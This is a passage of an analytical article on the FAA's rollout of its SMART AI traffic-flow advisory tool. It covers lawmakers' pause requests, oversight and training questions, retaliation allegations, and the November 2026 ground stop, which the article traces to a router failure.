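The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in September that it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so couldn't speak to its effect on controllers. It didn't call the system unsafe. Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, was more critical on launch day. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* quotes him as saying he had learned that controllers received no training on the system before local airports adopted it.

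Officials later said that training came before the national expansion, which doesn't necessarily contradict this. The FAA may have trained people between September and November, or trained the Washington specialists but not controllers. If controllers' procedures haven't changed, they may need little training. But the local managers who can reject a recommendation need to know when SMART tends to be wrong. Their power to reject is much less useful if they have had no chance to learn this.

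More than two dozen lawmakers sent the FAA a letter on October 9 asking it to pause SMART until it had answered their detailed questions (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). These included whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment and whether it had skipped any review to meet the launch date. The lawmakers also asked how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

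They asked how much weight staff should give SMART's advice, whether controllers and traffic managers can override it after local leaders have accepted it, and whether the FAA logs acceptances and refusals. They cited research showing that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, particularly when they are overworked. This is a reasonable worry because the FAA is thousands of controllers short, though the people who review SMART's recommendations are not the ones separating aircraft.

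The lawmakers also asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal guidance applies that category to AI used in traffic control systems, and requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. If SMART is only a planning layer, as the FAA argues, it might fall outside traffic control and not have to meet those requirements.

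On October 13, a group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine both SMART and FMDS. They wanted to know whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability and how it monitored them, according to MeriTalk. They also questioned the choice of Washington's crowded airspace for a first trial. They gave the GAO no deadline, and its audits usually take many months.

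One of their fears was that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", which fits generative AI better than the predictive kind the FAA describes. The related risk for SMART would be forecasting, with high confidence, a gap in a storm where none exists. Reviewers could find that error just as hard to spot.

FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's concerns. Beyer still helped lead the October 9 letter and called for independently verified tests and feedback from controllers.

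The expansion intensified the dispute. Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote on November 24 that they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated SMART before taking it nationwide. They asked for the validation data and details of the backup arrangements by November 30. They also mentioned reports that the agency might have retaliated against staff for warning about the safety of such a fast rollout. CNA reported that the agency declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

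The retaliation remains an allegation. If it is true, staff who fear punishment for complaining about the schedule may also keep quiet about the software's errors, and the FAA could mistake their silence for a good record. The FAA depends on its staff to report recommendations that looked good but turned out badly, because nobody else is in a position to notice most of them.

The FAA and the developer also have a reasonable case. SMART advises on flows, where mistakes are usually less dangerous, and people review each recommendation. Duffy has called it "dumb AI" to make the point. Buckendorf thinks much of the scepticism comes from people who haven't seen the technology, and has invited them to see it. A demonstration could correct the impression that a machine is directing aircraft, but it would not show critics how often the advice is wrong.

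At the December 1 hearing, Larsen argued that if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, the labour groups would be saying so, but that lawmakers were hearing the opposite. This is a fair challenge, although the FAA left the union out of the project, which makes it hard to tell whether the groups object to what SMART does or to how the agency introduced it. Including controllers in the trial would have taken the agency some time, but they might have become its most credible witnesses.

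### The ground stop three days later

On November 13, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The stop was the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and led to canceled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. Many people wondered whether the new AI system was involved.

*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled SMART out as a cause on the grounds that the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This would be a weak defence on its own, since systems that exchange no data can still share a network.

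*FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes a more convincing explanation that Bedford later gave Congress. A contractor's technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a new router after a first attempt had failed. The network became unstable at once, and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines. The FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and might fail, so it stopped the flights. Bedford's account gives a specific time, place and piece of equipment, none of them connected with SMART. The only evidence against SMART is that the two events happened in the same week.

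The ground stop will nevertheless complicate any assessment of the expansion. It disrupted the first week of national use so badly that the FAA would learn almost nothing about SMART by comparing that week with earlier ones. The agency would have to exclude those days, and probably several afterwards while aircraft and crews returned to their places.

The lawmakers' question about backup arrangements also becomes more important as the programme advances. If SMART fails now, traffic managers can still use the FAA's older flow system, which they know well. FMDS is due to replace that system. After that, a failure could leave them without both SMART's advice and their main source of flow information. They would have to rely on whatever backup the FAA has kept and whatever they still remember of working without the new system.
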